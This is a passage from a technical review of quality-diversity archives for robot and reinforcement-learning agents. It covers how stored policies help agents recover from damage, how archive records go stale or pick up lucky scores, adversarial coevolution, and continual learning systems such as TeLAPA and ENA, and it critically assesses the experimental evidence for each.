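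In those experiments, a simulated walker learned ten policies for standing or walking with α at 0.9. The researchers then imposed five kinds of change, including motors that cut out repeatedly. They ran each policy ten times under the new conditions, picked the best, and ran it 40 more times. For small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task. For larger ones, its reward was 1.5 to 2 times as high.

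That factor includes whatever a robot gains from choosing the best of ten. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, with ten policies trained on the task reward alone. Picking a policy took 100 runs as well, far more than the eight trials that the damaged hexapod typically needed, so the test is better evidence of whether a working policy existed than of how quickly a robot could find it. The test was stricter than Kumar and colleagues' in one respect, because Zahavy and colleagues chose their settings based on quality and diversity in training, without using the results after a change.

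### Diversity or just more policies?

In a broader comparison, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) tested four quality-diversity methods (MAP-Elites, PGA-MAP-Elites, and versions of both that learn their descriptors with AURORA) against four methods built on DIAYN, SMERL and DADS, a relative of DIAYN. Each method trained five times, for two hours per run, on the same kind of graphics card. The researchers then changed gravity or the strength of one leg on three simulated robots, and moved the target in a maze.

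When gravity or leg strength changed by less than half, the two quality-diversity methods that use gradients did about as well as the reinforcement learning methods. In the most extreme conditions, a quality-diversity method came first in 10 of 12 cases. At a quarter of normal gravity, for example, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its performance, whereas the reinforcement learning methods lost at least 60%.

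This result cannot show that diversity made the difference, because the methods also differed in their learning algorithms and in the number of policies. The reinforcement learning methods each learned five skills, because they tend to become unstable with many more, while the archives had room for 1,024 policies. The researchers ran every policy 100 times under each new condition and kept the best. That takes 500 runs for five skills and 102,400 for a full archive, which is too many for a damaged robot to carry out. The best of a thousand policies will also often beat the best of five, even if the thousand are no more varied.

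In the same data, two quality-diversity methods, MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites, had almost the same QD-score on the four-legged robot, about 908,000 and 919,000. But the best policy from MAP-Elites earned 425, and the best from PGA-MAP-Elites earned 1,450. The half-cheetah's archives showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Under mild changes, the methods without gradients did worse on every robot. Archives with equal QD-scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are after a change, and for mild changes the quality of the best policies seems to matter more than how much of the grid the archive fills.

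A later study points the same way. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, train one network, QDAC, to carry out any behaviour z that a user requests. One critic predicts the reward, V, and another predicts the average features that the policy will produce, ψ (here a sum that the factor 1 − γ turns into an average). The network maximises

(1 − λ) · V − λ · ‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖

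The weight λ rises when the robot fails to produce the requested behaviour and falls when it succeeds, so the robot first learns to move as asked and then learns to do so well. On most of the training tasks, QDAC and QDAC-MB, a version that learns a model of the world, carried out a wider range of behaviours than the rival quality-diversity methods. One rival, PPGA, found fewer reliable policies, but they performed better.

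The researchers then changed the conditions without retraining. The method with the widest range of behaviours did not come out ahead overall:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid must clear hurdles | QDAC-MB best |
| Humanoid's left knee motor weakens or fails | PPGA best, though QDAC kept walking with the motor dead |
| Four-legged robot in altered gravity | PPGA and DOMiNO slightly ahead of QDAC-MB; QDAC did not adapt |
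| Two-legged walker on altered friction | PPGA and DCG-ME marginally ahead of QDAC |

PPGA beat the basic version of QDAC on three of the four changes with fewer but better policies. In Zuo and colleagues' tests of a frozen archive, success also rose with the average reward of the elites and hardly depended on how much of the grid they filled.

Kumar and colleagues' comparison of five varied policies with five ordinary ones is the closest to a controlled test, and it still favours diversity. Allard and colleagues also found that, on the hexapod, leg patterns produced by a search for variety worked better than random ones. Both results concern a choice among alternatives that already perform well. There is much less evidence that filling the remaining cells of a grid with weak policies helps prepare for change.

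### Which differences count

Variety helps only when the behaviours differ in a way that is relevant to the change. Suppose an archive holds 100 gaits sorted by body height, all of which push off with the left middle leg. The archive has full coverage, but losing that leg makes every gait useless, so by the earlier arithmetic the gaits form a single group. Six gaits that each manage without a different leg would protect the robot against the loss of any one leg. On a slippery floor, however, all six might slide while a low crouching gait from the first archive kept its grip.

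Using every descriptor that might matter isn't practical, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors, a problem Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set out to avoid. If a designer adds a descriptor with ten intervals that is irrelevant to the change, the robot gets ten versions of each old alternative, and the search has a tenth as many evaluations for each cell.

Experiments suggest that the choice of descriptor often makes little difference to recovery. A damaged hexapod typically did almost as well with random descriptors as with the usual one, though the bad runs were worse. Chalumeau and colleagues found that descriptors learned by AURORA gave almost as good results after a change as descriptors chosen by hand. In both cases, the candidate measurements all described the robots' movement, and the changes also affected movement, so the findings don't show what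 happens if the descriptor misses the relevant feature altogether.

Zahavy and colleagues tested how far diversity in one set of features carries over to another. They trained some agents to differ in raw joint measurements and others to differ in features the network had learned. Measured on the joints, the first group had a diversity score of 1.21 and the second 1.01. Measured on the learned features, the scores were 2.14 and 2.35. Each group was somewhat more diverse by the measure it had trained on, but most of the diversity appeared under both measures. This is reassuring about learned features, although it does not show whether the policies depend on different parts of the body.

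Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore proposed a more direct remedy, called meta-evolution, which searches for the descriptor as well as the policies. An outer search generates ways of combining many measurements into a short descriptor, builds an archive with each, and scores each descriptor by how well the simulated robot recovers from damage using that archive. Descriptors that lead to better recovery produce the next generation. The method therefore optimises for recovery, which coverage and QD-score do not measure. But the designer must supply examples of damage for the scoring, so the protection is most convincing for injuries that resemble those examples.

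A designer can use the same kind of test to find out how many real alternatives an existing archive has. The designer runs each policy under a range of simulated changes, notes which policies fail together, and finds the smallest set that covers all the changes. Two policies are enough for Kumar and colleagues' hopper, because either policy 1 or policy 5 earned the highest reward at every strength of push they list, from none to 90.

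## How do archives go out of date, and what does re-evaluation cost?

An agent chooses among its stored policies by their recorded fitness and descriptors, and an injury can make thousands of these records wrong at once. Re-evaluation means running stored policies again under current conditions to correct their records. Running thousands of policies again can take more time than the agent has.

### Four faults in the records

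| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded fitness is out of date | A motor weakens, and a gait recorded at 0.30 metres per second now reaches 0.10 | The agent tries bad policies first and may never get to the good ones |
| The recorded descriptor is out of date | The same gait now drags a foot that it used to lift | The policy sits in the wrong cell, among policies that it no longer resembles |
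| The descriptor space has moved | AURORA retrains the network that computes its descriptors | Old and new descriptors are not comparable, even though every policy behaves as before |
| The record was never right | A sensor error made a slow gait look fast in its only run | The slow gait keeps its cell and shuts out better ones |

An entry is stale if its recorded fitness or descriptor no longer matches what the policy does. A moved descriptor space is the easiest fault to repair, because a program that has kept the sensor data from earlier runs can recompute the descriptors without running any policy. Repairing the other three faults requires running the policies again.

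The harm a wrong descriptor does depends on how the agent uses it. The search that Cully and colleagues designed for the hexapod never remeasures a gait's descriptor. It uses the old descriptors to decide which other gaits a trial gives evidence about, so it can still work after every gait has changed, as long as gaits with similar old descriptors still succeed or fail together. Reset-free Trial-and-Error, by contrast, plans with the descriptors themselves, so Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues had the robot relearn them.

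### When entries fall into the same cell

Wrong descriptors can also hide a loss of diversity. Take the four-legged robot whose archive ended up with six gaits, sorted by how long the left and right feet stay on the ground:

| | Left feet low | Left feet middle | Left feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right feet high** | empty | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Right feet middle** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| **Right feet low** | empty | empty | 0.15 |

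Suppose that the motors on the left side weaken. The robot lifts its left feet later, so every gait from the first two columns moves one column to the right, and all six gaits get slower. The 0.10 gait now walks at 0.08 and lands in the same cell as the old 0.12 gait, which has dropped to 0.05. The 0.20 gait now walks at 0.09 and lands on the old 0.07 gait, which has dropped to 0.06. Only the faster gait in each pair keeps the cell:

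| | Left feet low | Left feet middle | Left feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right feet high** | empty | empty | 0.08 |
| **Right feet middle** | empty | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| **Right feet low** | empty | empty | 0.11 |

Coverage falls from 67% to 44%, and the QD-score from 0.69 to 0.32. Most of this loss happened before re-evaluation, as the gaits became slower and more alike, but the old records did not show it. But MAP-Elites would also delete the two gaits that lost their cells. One of them was the second-fastest in its row before the fault, and the robot will not get it back if someone repairs the motors.

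### Dynamic Quality-Diversity

Gallotta and colleagues studied how to keep an archive correct as conditions keep changing during a search. Their method, Dynamic Quality-Diversity, must detect a change without an external signal and then correct the archive without re-evaluating everything.

To notice a change, the program re-runs a few stored policies in each round and compares the results with the records. Any difference at all counts as a change. Gallotta and colleagues tested two ways of picking the policies to check:

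- **Oldest entries.** The program draws a sample in which policies are more likely to appear the longer ago it last ran them.
- **Entries about to be replaced.** The program looks at the cells in which new policies would land and re-runs the elites already there. It needs up-to-date scores for those elites anyway, since otherwise an outdated high score could keep out a better newcomer.

Once the program has detected a change, it re-evaluates only the elites that new policies might replace. One re-evaluation can lead to others. In the example above, a new gait arrives in the centre cell, so the program re-runs the elite there and finds that it now belongs one cell to the right. The elite already in that cell also has an old record, so the program must re-run it too, and it may now belong in another cell. Gallotta and colleagues call these cascading re-evaluations. Because of them, the number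 of runs in a round can't be known in advance.

The researchers tested the method with MAP-Elites and CMA-ME on two simulated tasks, changing the conditions every ten rounds. In the sphere task, a solution is a list of 100 numbers, and its score depends on how close it is to a centre point. They moved the centre and shifted the descriptors directly. In the lunar lander task, a small controller lands a spacecraft, and the descriptor consists of where the craft touches down and how fast it is falling. They changed the wind, which altered scores and descriptors indirectly.

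They built an ideal archive each round as a yardstick, by re-running all the current elites and sorting them into an empty grid. The survival rate is the share of elites that still hold a cell in that archive. The table shows the averages when each algorithm generates new policies in its normal way.

| Task and algorithm | No updates | Checking entries about to be replaced | Checking oldest entries | Re-running everything after a change |
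|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, MAP-Elites | 73% | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Sphere, CMA-ME | 58% | 66% | 90% | 100% |
| Lander, MAP-Elites | 59% | 63% | 74% | 99% |
| Lander, CMA-ME | 44% | 49% | 78% | 100% |

Checking the oldest entries worked better throughout. Gallotta and colleagues suggest that the other method misses changes because many new policies land in empty cells, where there is no old elite to check.

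The paper is inconsistent about the lander. In the text, checking the oldest entries is significantly better than no updates, but in the results table the difference is significant for CMA-ME and not for MAP-Elites. The MAP-Elites figures are 59% ± 7 points without updates and 74% ± 4 points with the oldest entries checked. These ranges do not overlap, so the gain is probably real, but it comes from five runs.

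The survival rate also overstates how accurate the archive still is. In the worked example, four of six gaits kept a cell, a survival rate of 67%, although all six recorded speeds were wrong. Gallotta and colleagues therefore measured the errors in the survivors' records separately. On the lander, where a landing counts as a success at 200 points, the typical error in MAP-Elites' recorded scores was about 18 points without updates, 15 with checks on the oldest entries, and 5 with full re-evaluation. The partial methods kept more of the right policies in the archive, but none of them significantly reduced the error in those policies' scores.

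### What partial re-evaluation saves

Gallotta and colleagues also counted the evaluations needed after each change to bring the survival rate to 75%. The percentages in the table show how often each method reached that rate before the next change. The average evaluation counts include only those cases, so a method that usually fails but needs few evaluations when it succeeds can look better than it is.

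| MAP-Elites | Sphere | Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 100 (30%) | 50 (22%) |
| Checking entries about to be replaced | 224 (83%) | 80 (22%) |
| Checking oldest entries | 315 (99.7%) | 142 (47%) |
| Re-running everything | 1,941 (99.8%) | 522 (99%) |

On the sphere task, checking the oldest entries succeeded almost as often as full re-evaluation, at 16% of the cost. The paper gives a lower figure of 12% for both 50% and 75% survival, but that figure comes from the other detection method, which reached 75% survival after only about five in six changes. On the lander task, no partial method came close to full re-evaluation at reaching 75% survival. Checking the oldest entries reached 50% survival as often as full re-evaluation did, at 31% of the cost.

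These experiments measured the archive's accuracy, but no agent had to use it to recover. The method also assumes that running the same policy twice under the same conditions gives exactly the same result. A real robot never walks at exactly the same speed twice, so every check would detect a change. Gallotta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a tolerance or combining their method with one designed to handle noise.

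### Re-running an archive on a robot

Re-running all 13,000 of the hexapod's gaits would take about 29 hours, at about eight seconds a trial including pauses. The median guided search after damage took 66 seconds, so the robot could run more than 1,500 searches of that length in the same time. Re-running a sixth of the archive would still take almost five hours. The robot would also wear during the trials, so the first new records might be out of date before it finished.

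A guided search needs much less testing because it looks for only one gait that works and does not try to correct the archive. It relies on what Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call the transferability hypothesis, which holds that behaviours that do not use the damaged part should work much as they did before, so their old records remain informative. The lander experiments had no such unaffected group to fall back on. Gallotta and colleagues found that the wind changed the results of every controller they checked.

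Full re-evaluation makes sense when each trial is quick. The computer that built the hexapod's archive ran about 33 simulated trials per second, so it could re-run all the gaits in under seven minutes. But the simulator would have to include the damage, so a person or a program would first have to work out what had broken. Robots have difficulty diagnosing themselves because different faults can produce similar sensor readings.

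Re-evaluation is also more useful when an agent will draw on the archive many times. A robot that only has to walk home needs one gait, but one that must turn, climb and carry loads for months with permanent damage could benefit from correcting more of the archive. Re-evaluation is also more useful while a search is still using old elites as parents, which is the situation that Dynamic Quality-Diversity addresses.

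However, overwriting records is a poor choice if the old conditions may return. In the lander experiments, the wind sometimes drifted back to an earlier strength, and old records became accurate again without re-evaluation. Gallotta and colleagues propose, as future work, storing old solutions for such cases. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes an agent that sorts its stored specialists by the physics it detects instead of by a behaviour descriptor. The agent can therefore keep a policy learned on ice while it walks on dry ground.

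### Lucky records

Some scores in an archive are wrong even though conditions have not changed. Suppose a search tries 100 gaits in one cell, all with a true speed of 0.20 metres per second, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 0.275 on average, and MAP-Elites keeps that gait with that score. A later gait with a true speed of 0.23 will probably score lower and be discarded. The overestimate tends to grow as the search tries more gaits.

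Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe the effect of errors in the descriptor. If a sensor misses a foot touching the ground, a fast four-legged gait may be stored in the cell for three-legged gaits. It then displaces every real three-legged gait, because none can match its speed. This is especially harmful for recovery, because a robot that has lost a leg will look in that cell for a gait.

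*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) tests how many entries in an archive are real by re-running every elite 512 times and using the median fitness and descriptor to sort the elites into an empty grid. It calls the result the corrected archive, while *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected one an illusory archive. On a simulated two-legged walker, generating only random policies produced a better corrected archive than MAP-Elites, which had been optimising scores that were partly luck.

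The obvious remedy is to run each new policy several times and store the average. With 32 runs, the error in the example shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.005, and the best of 100 equally good gaits scores about 0.213 instead of 0.275. But 1,024 runs per round are then enough to test only 32 new policies instead of 1,024. In Flageat and Cully's tests, this method performed surprisingly poorly on the harder tasks. They think it rejects early policies that work only some of the time, which are often the ancestors of good ones.

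Other methods admit new policies easily and question them later:

| Method | How it deals with luck | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-Grid | Keeps many policies in each cell and lets newcomers replace any of them, however good their scores | Has difficulty settling on the best policies, and fails when descriptor noise is large compared with the cells |
| Adaptive-Sampling | Re-runs an elite each time a newcomer challenges it | Runs must follow one another, so it is slow on parallel hardware |
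| Archive-Sampling | Re-runs the whole archive every round | Needs a budget larger than the archive |
| Extract-ME | Spends a quarter of each round's runs on stored elites, mostly those ranked highest in their cells | Its tests did not address how consistently a policy repeats its behaviour |

Deep-Grid did best on three of Flageat and Cully's four tasks: a robot arm, a hexapod and the walker. On the fourth and hardest task, a simulated four-legged robot, Archive-Sampling and a variant of it were clearly better once the budget was large enough.

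Flageat and colleagues designed Extract-ME, the 2025 successor, to work with fewer runs. It removes some elites from the archive, runs them again alongside the new policies, and puts them back wherever their combined measurements place them. Each cell stores up to eight policies, so it does not become empty when its elite moves away. With 1,024 runs per round, Extract-ME matched the best rival on each task and beat all of them on the four-legged robot. Archive-Sampling could not run at that setting because its two layers of 1,024 cells needed 2,048 runs. The researchers also added the same mechanism to PGA-MAP-Elites, using 96 of the 128 runs per round for new policies and 32 for old ones. The corrected archives were better on all three tasks with the same total number of runs.

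Averages do not show whether a policy is dependable. A robot with a hopping gait may be fast on most runs but fall whenever it starts with a leg in the wrong position. MAP-Elites tends to favour such erratic policies because their descriptors vary between runs, which gives them a chance to enter many cells. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* introduces ARIA, which adjusts the policies in a finished archive so that their descriptors vary less and their fitness rises. Flageat and colleagues left ARIA out of their comparison partly because it needs at least ten times as many runs as the other methods.

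Researchers still simply repeat evaluations where simulation takes little compute. TeLAPA, a system for agents that learn a series of tasks, runs each candidate for 50 episodes before deciding whether to store it, according to *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026). With 1,000 candidates, that comes to 50,000 episodes for one archive.

Averaging over all past measurements reduces noise, but after a change the old measurements are misleading. If a gait has nine measurements of 0.30 and then reaches only 0.04 because a leg has broken, its average is still 0.27. A program that instead discards old data at the first surprise will throw away good records after one unlucky run. Running the gait a few more times would show whether its performance had really changed, but this uses up trials, and a damaged robot has few to spare. Gallotta and colleagues suggest Deep-Grid as a starting point for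 handling both noise and change, though they did not test the combination.

### Opponents that change

In a contest, a policy's fitness is its score against a particular opponent. Its descriptor can also depend on the opponent. For example, a mouse may run in circles to escape one cat and in a straight line to escape another. A change of opponent can therefore make every record in the archive out of date, even if the policies, their bodies and the physics stay the same.

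*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) presents GAME, a method that improves two sides in turn. In the main experiment, a simulated battle, GAME searches for Red strategies against 100 fixed Blue ones, then searches for Blue strategies against a fixed set of 100 of the best and most varied Red ones. It keeps a separate archive of up to 25 cells for each opponent, so a strategy competes only with others that faced the same opponent.

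When Red's turn comes again, its 2,500 stored strategies have scores against opponents that are no longer in use. Running all of them against 100 new opponents would take 250,000 battles, but the budget for the whole round is 100,000. GAME re-runs only the 100 Red strategies it had already picked as opponents for Blue, which takes 10,000 battles.

This partial re-evaluation was worth doing, because a version that started each round with an empty archive produced significantly weaker strategies. However, about 90% of that version's strategies in each round posed a new kind of challenge, while the share for the full method fell from 80% to 60%. Starting from old elites seems to produce stronger but less novel strategies, although each version was run only three times.

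To test how much luck affected the scores, Anne and colleagues also repeated all the battles from one run with different random events. Individual scores changed by 0.18 on average, but the ranking of the strategies stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. Each strategy had fought 1,000 opponents, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. An agent that has tried a strategy only once, against one opponent, should trust the result much less.

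High scores in such an archive can mean only that the opponents were weak. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) therefore test finished sets of policies against opponents from every version of the method. One measure is a set's worst result when its best policy is chosen for each opponent. Another is the worst result of the set's most reliable single policy.

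The difference between these two measures shows what an archive can add when the opponent changes. In a game where a fast cat with a wide turning circle chases a slower, more agile mouse, a score above 0.5 means that the cat catches the mouse. With the best version of the method, the most reliable single cat scored only 0.40 against its most difficult mouse, which escaped. But for every mouse, the set contained some cat that scored at least 0.81 against it, and for every cat, it contained some mouse that escaped. As in rock-paper-scissors, neither side had a policy that always won, and both gained from having several.

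Getting these sets required choosing opponents by running every elite against every previous opponent, the kind of full tournament GAME was designed to avoid. With GAME's original way of choosing opponents, at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set. The benefit also depends on the game. In Pong, all versions scored 0.50, a draw, against their most difficult opponents.

The score of 0.81 is for a cat that already knows which policy to use. A cat that meets an unfamiliar mouse would have to try policies until it found the right one, and the mouse could change its own policy before then.

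## Do archives help agents that keep learning?

In most of the experiments so far, agents ran their stored policies unchanged. An agent that keeps learning can also train a stored policy further, so the policy does not have to work immediately under the new conditions, as long as it is a good starting point. Researchers have tested this in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward over a sequence of tasks or conditions without starting over each time.

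### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

When an agent has only one neural network, training on a new task changes the weights that its old skills relied on. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill catastrophic forgetting. Vicco Zarate and Vicco demonstrate it in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* using CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. A network trained with the PPO algorithm kept a long, heavy pole up for 498 steps on average under Jupiter's gravity. After further training with a lighter pole under Earth's gravity, the same network managed 22 steps on Jupiter.

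A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning anything new, even if it still performs its old tasks well. Some of its units stop responding, its weights grow and its gradients shrink, but no single cause fully explains the problem.

Saving a copy of the network after each task prevents forgetting, because later training doesn't change the copy. But the copy may still be a poor starting point for learning a new task. Lillo and Cheney point out in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* that a fully trained network is often a worse starting point than random weights. They therefore save a group of policies that can all do the current task but behave differently, hoping that one will adapt well to the next.

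### How TeLAPA works

Their system, TeLAPA (Transfer-Enabled Latent-Aligned Policy Archives), receives a signal whenever one task ends and another begins. It works as follows:

1. Train a base policy on the first task with PPO.
2. Build an archive around it. MAP-Elites mutates stored policies 1,000 times and keeps mutants that still succeed at the task and behave differently enough from the policies already stored. The archive has no grid. The program adjusts the minimum distance between entries so that it holds about 256 policies.
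3. When a new task arrives, draw up a short list from the archives of all earlier tasks. The list starts with a policy of high recorded fitness. Each further choice is the policy whose nearest neighbour on the list is furthest away, which keeps near-copies off the list.
4. Give each candidate a short adaptation probe. The program loads the candidate's weights, trains them briefly on the new task and records the success rate as it changes. It discards candidates that end well below the best one, then scores the rest on their final success and how fast they improved.
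5. Return to the winner's original weights and train them fully on the new task.
6. Build an archive for this task, or update the existing one if the task has come up before.

A probe can select a candidate that fails at first but succeeds after a little training, whereas the trials of a damaged robot measure only how well a policy works now.

The short list depends on distances between behaviours, which TeLAPA measures using a learned descriptor. An encoder network turns the record of an episode (where the agent was, what it did, whether it held a key and so on) into eight numbers. The encoder is trained further after every task, so old descriptors become outdated, as they do in AURORA.

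TeLAPA limits this drift by keeping a set of reference episodes, called anchors. While the encoder learns from new episodes, a penalty keeps its output for the anchors close to what the previous version produced. The program then re-embeds the archives, which means recomputing every policy's descriptor with the updated encoder:

z = N( (1/M) · [φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τₘ)] )

Here τ₁ to τₘ are the policy's M stored episodes, φ is the new encoder, and N puts the average on the same scale for all archives. The program re-runs policies only if too many of them lack stored episodes.

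### Results in grid worlds

Lillo and Cheney tested TeLAPA on five MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves through a small grid, sees only part of it, and earns a reward only for completing the task. The tasks ranged from reaching a named object to finding a hidden key in a maze. The agent learned all five in order of difficulty, then repeated them with new random layouts.

The table gives averages over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The threshold for each task is 90% of the best success rate that agents trained from scratch reached on average. The last column shows how much success on a learned task had changed by the end of the sequence.

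| Method | Success rate | Million steps to threshold on a revisit | Tasks learned when first trained | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 0.706 ± 0.08 | 3.35 ± 2.09 | 50% | −63% |
| TeLAPA without maintenance | 0.507 ± 0.10 | 5.59 ± 2.49 | 38% | −70% |
| One stored policy per task | 0.525 ± 0.02 | 5.49 ± 2.33 | 30% | +1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.588 ± 0.09 | 6.55 ± 2.42 | 37% | −70% |
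| Shrink-and-perturb | 0.586 ± 0.08 | 6.30 ± 2.20 | 40% | −41% |
| EWC | 0.487 ± 0.06 | 5.58 ± 2.53 | 41% | −2% |

Fine-tuning keeps training one network. Shrink-and-perturb does the same, but before each task it shrinks the weights slightly and adds noise, to help the network learn again. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

TeLAPA had the highest success rate, clearly above that of one stored policy per task, but its interval overlaps with those of fine-tuning and shrink-and-perturb. For steps to the threshold, its interval overlaps with that of every other method in the table. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but they leave the size of the speed advantage very uncertain.

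The last column may look odd for a system meant to preserve old skills. By another measure, the absolute drop in success over all earlier tasks, TeLAPA forgot more than any of its rivals. This measure makes some rivals look better than they are, because a method can't forget a task it never learned, but the rival that stored one policy per task kept nearly everything it had learned. Lillo and Cheney therefore claim that TeLAPA learns more tasks and relearns them faster, not that it avoids forgetting. They also measured only how well the whole system relearned, so the results don't show whether its networks stayed plastic.

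The order of the tasks made a large difference. The table shows success rates when only the sequence changed.

| Sequence | TeLAPA | Without maintenance | One stored policy per task | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, easy to hard | 0.706 | 0.507 | 0.525 | 0.588 |
| Five tasks, hard to easy | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.514 | 0.590 |
| Five tasks, mixed order | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.513 | 0.807 |
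| Eight tasks, starting with the original five | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.624 |

The version without maintenance never updates its encoder. It did much worse than the full system in the original order, and Lillo and Cheney conclude that storing policies is not enough without re-embedding. The gap almost disappeared in the reversed and mixed orders. TeLAPA reached the threshold in 1.60 million steps in the reversed order, compared with 1.74 million without maintenance, and in 0.95 million steps in the mixed order, compared with 0.99 million. Re-embedding therefore seems to matter in some orders and hardly at all in others, and the experiments do not show why.

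A change to the reward also removed TeLAPA's lead in success rate. When every method received a bonus during training for reaching states it had rarely visited in the current episode, shrink-and-perturb succeeded in 72% of cases and TeLAPA in 68%. TeLAPA still reached the threshold in the fewest steps on average. Part of its original advantage may have come from exploring better when rewards were rare, which a simpler method can also do.

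### What the archive costs

TeLAPA used 86 million environment steps to build archives and probe candidates, on top of the training budget that all the methods shared. That is about 8.6 million extra steps for each of the ten visits to a task. On a revisited task, it reached the threshold 3.2 million steps sooner than fine-tuning did. Every step takes time and causes wear on a physical robot, so the robot would spend more steps than it saved unless it could do the extra work in a simulator.

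The increase in computing time was smaller. A run took 20 hours, compared with 15 for fine-tuning, and the extra work was split fairly evenly between building archives, probing candidates and maintaining the encoder. Peak memory rose from 10 to 53 gigabytes. The stored archives and related data took up 140 megabytes, compared with about 3 for storing one policy per task.

### Is the best policy the best starting point?

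A system that keeps one policy per task would usually keep the one that performs best. Lillo and Cheney tested whether that policy also transfers best to a new task. For each pair of old and new tasks, they took the stored policies whose fitness on the old task was close enough to the best, and compared their performance on the new task after a short probe. In 35.5% of pairs, one of the other policies did better than the one with the highest fitness on the old task.

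So the best policy was at least as good as the alternatives in almost two thirds of pairs. The 35.5% is probably too high, because it compares one policy with the best of a group and counts any lead, however small. If all the policies were equally good and the probes slightly noisy, one of the others would often come out ahead by luck, just as policies with lucky scores win cells in an archive. Running the winners again would show how many of the leads were real.

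The competent policies did differ in behaviour. In a typical pair, a quarter of them differed from the best policy by at least 79% of the largest distance found among all the candidates. But policies close to the best one did better on some new tasks and worse on others, with differences centred near zero. The archive can therefore contain a better starting point, but the agent cannot reliably recognise it from its descriptor and has to use the probes to find it.

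Adding more variety did not raise the average success rate. Lillo and Cheney sometimes let the search mutate policies from other tasks' archives, chosen partly for being unlike those already present. The average success rate was 0.706 without this, 0.636 when it happened 10% of the time, and 0.598 at 30%. The intervals overlap, but the averages don't support adding variety for its own sake. Lillo and Cheney conclude that diversity has to be relevant to the skills that later tasks need.

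### Friction that changes and returns

An appendix to *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* reports a test that more closely resembles the earlier experiments with damaged robots. Three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, learned to move at five levels of ground friction, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and then went through all five again. The score is the reward divided by a reference value, capped at 1.

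| Robot | Fine-tuning | One stored policy per friction level | TeLAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.379 | 0.292 | 0.317 |
| Hopper | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.629 |
| Walker | 0.883 | 0.476 | 0.779 |

Fine-tuning had a higher average than TeLAPA on two of the three robots, and TeLAPA's lead on the third, the hopper, is within the margin of error. Friction rose in small steps within each cycle, so the latest policy was usually a good starting point, which probably helped fine-tuning.

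TeLAPA kept more of what it had learned than fine-tuning did. By the end, the walker's score on earlier friction levels had fallen by 0.395 with fine-tuning but risen by 0.215 with TeLAPA. The hopper's score had fallen by 0.581 with fine-tuning and by 0.179 with TeLAPA. Fine-tuning would be better on the half-cheetah and the walker if the agent only has to do well in current conditions, but the archive might be preferable if it must return to old conditions without much retraining. Lillo and Cheney present this test as a proof of concept, and they reused TeLAPA's MiniGrid settings without tuning them for the robots.

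### Detecting the change without a label

Outside a laboratory, no one tells an agent when the friction changes. Vicco Zarate and Vicco built the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA) to detect such changes itself. It evolves a population of small networks by mutation and selection, without gradients, and searches harder when its performance drops. It saves frozen copies of successful policies, grouped by the physics in which they succeeded.

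For each group, ENA keeps a simple model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It adds up the evidence that the predictions have started to fail:

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, 0) + log( p(zₜ) / q(zₜ) )

The prediction error at step t is zₜ. Its probability is q(zₜ) if the physics have not changed, and p(zₜ) according to a model fitted to the most recent errors. Ordinary errors keep the running score S near zero, while a run of unusual errors raises it. An alarm is triggered when S passes log(10⁸), or about 18.4. If every error after a change adds 3 to S, the alarm comes at the seventh step.

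An alarm can also mean that the agent has reached an unfamiliar state under the old physics, so ENA collects another 50 steps before checking whether the physics have changed. If they have, it looks for the stored model that best explains the recent steps. If none fits well enough, it starts a new group.

This worked on CartPole but failed on the half-cheetah, possibly because a linear model could not describe a running body well and a new gait looked like new physics. In a test with two real changes, the detector reported 26 on average. The researchers replaced it with a fixed 64-step sequence of test movements that the robot performs after every episode. Since the movements are always the same, a different response points to different physics. This version met all the targets for detecting and telling apart the conditions in 29 of 30 runs. However, the robot has to be put back in a standard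 position each time, which is seldom possible in the field.

### Bayesian policy reuse

Knowing roughly which physics apply does not settle which stored policy to run. ENA uses Bayesian policy reuse, a method that Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy published in 2016. The agent holds a belief β(j), the probability that it is now in condition j, and an expected score μ(j, π) for each policy π in each condition. It runs the policy with the highest value of

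Σ β(j) · μ(j, π), summed over all conditions j

After the episode, it updates the belief:

new β(j) ∝ β(j) · Normal(u; μ(j, π), 0.2²) · exp(Lⱼ)

The middle factor measures how well condition j explains the score u the policy just earned, allowing a standard deviation of 0.2. Lⱼ measures how well the physics model for condition j explains the observed movements.

On CartPole, a stored policy's expected score starts at 1 (task solved) in its own condition and 0.5 in any other. Suppose conditions A and B seem equally likely, and the agent runs a policy from A that scores 0.6. That score is about 6.5 times as likely under B, so the agent's belief in A falls from 50% to 13% before it considers the physics.

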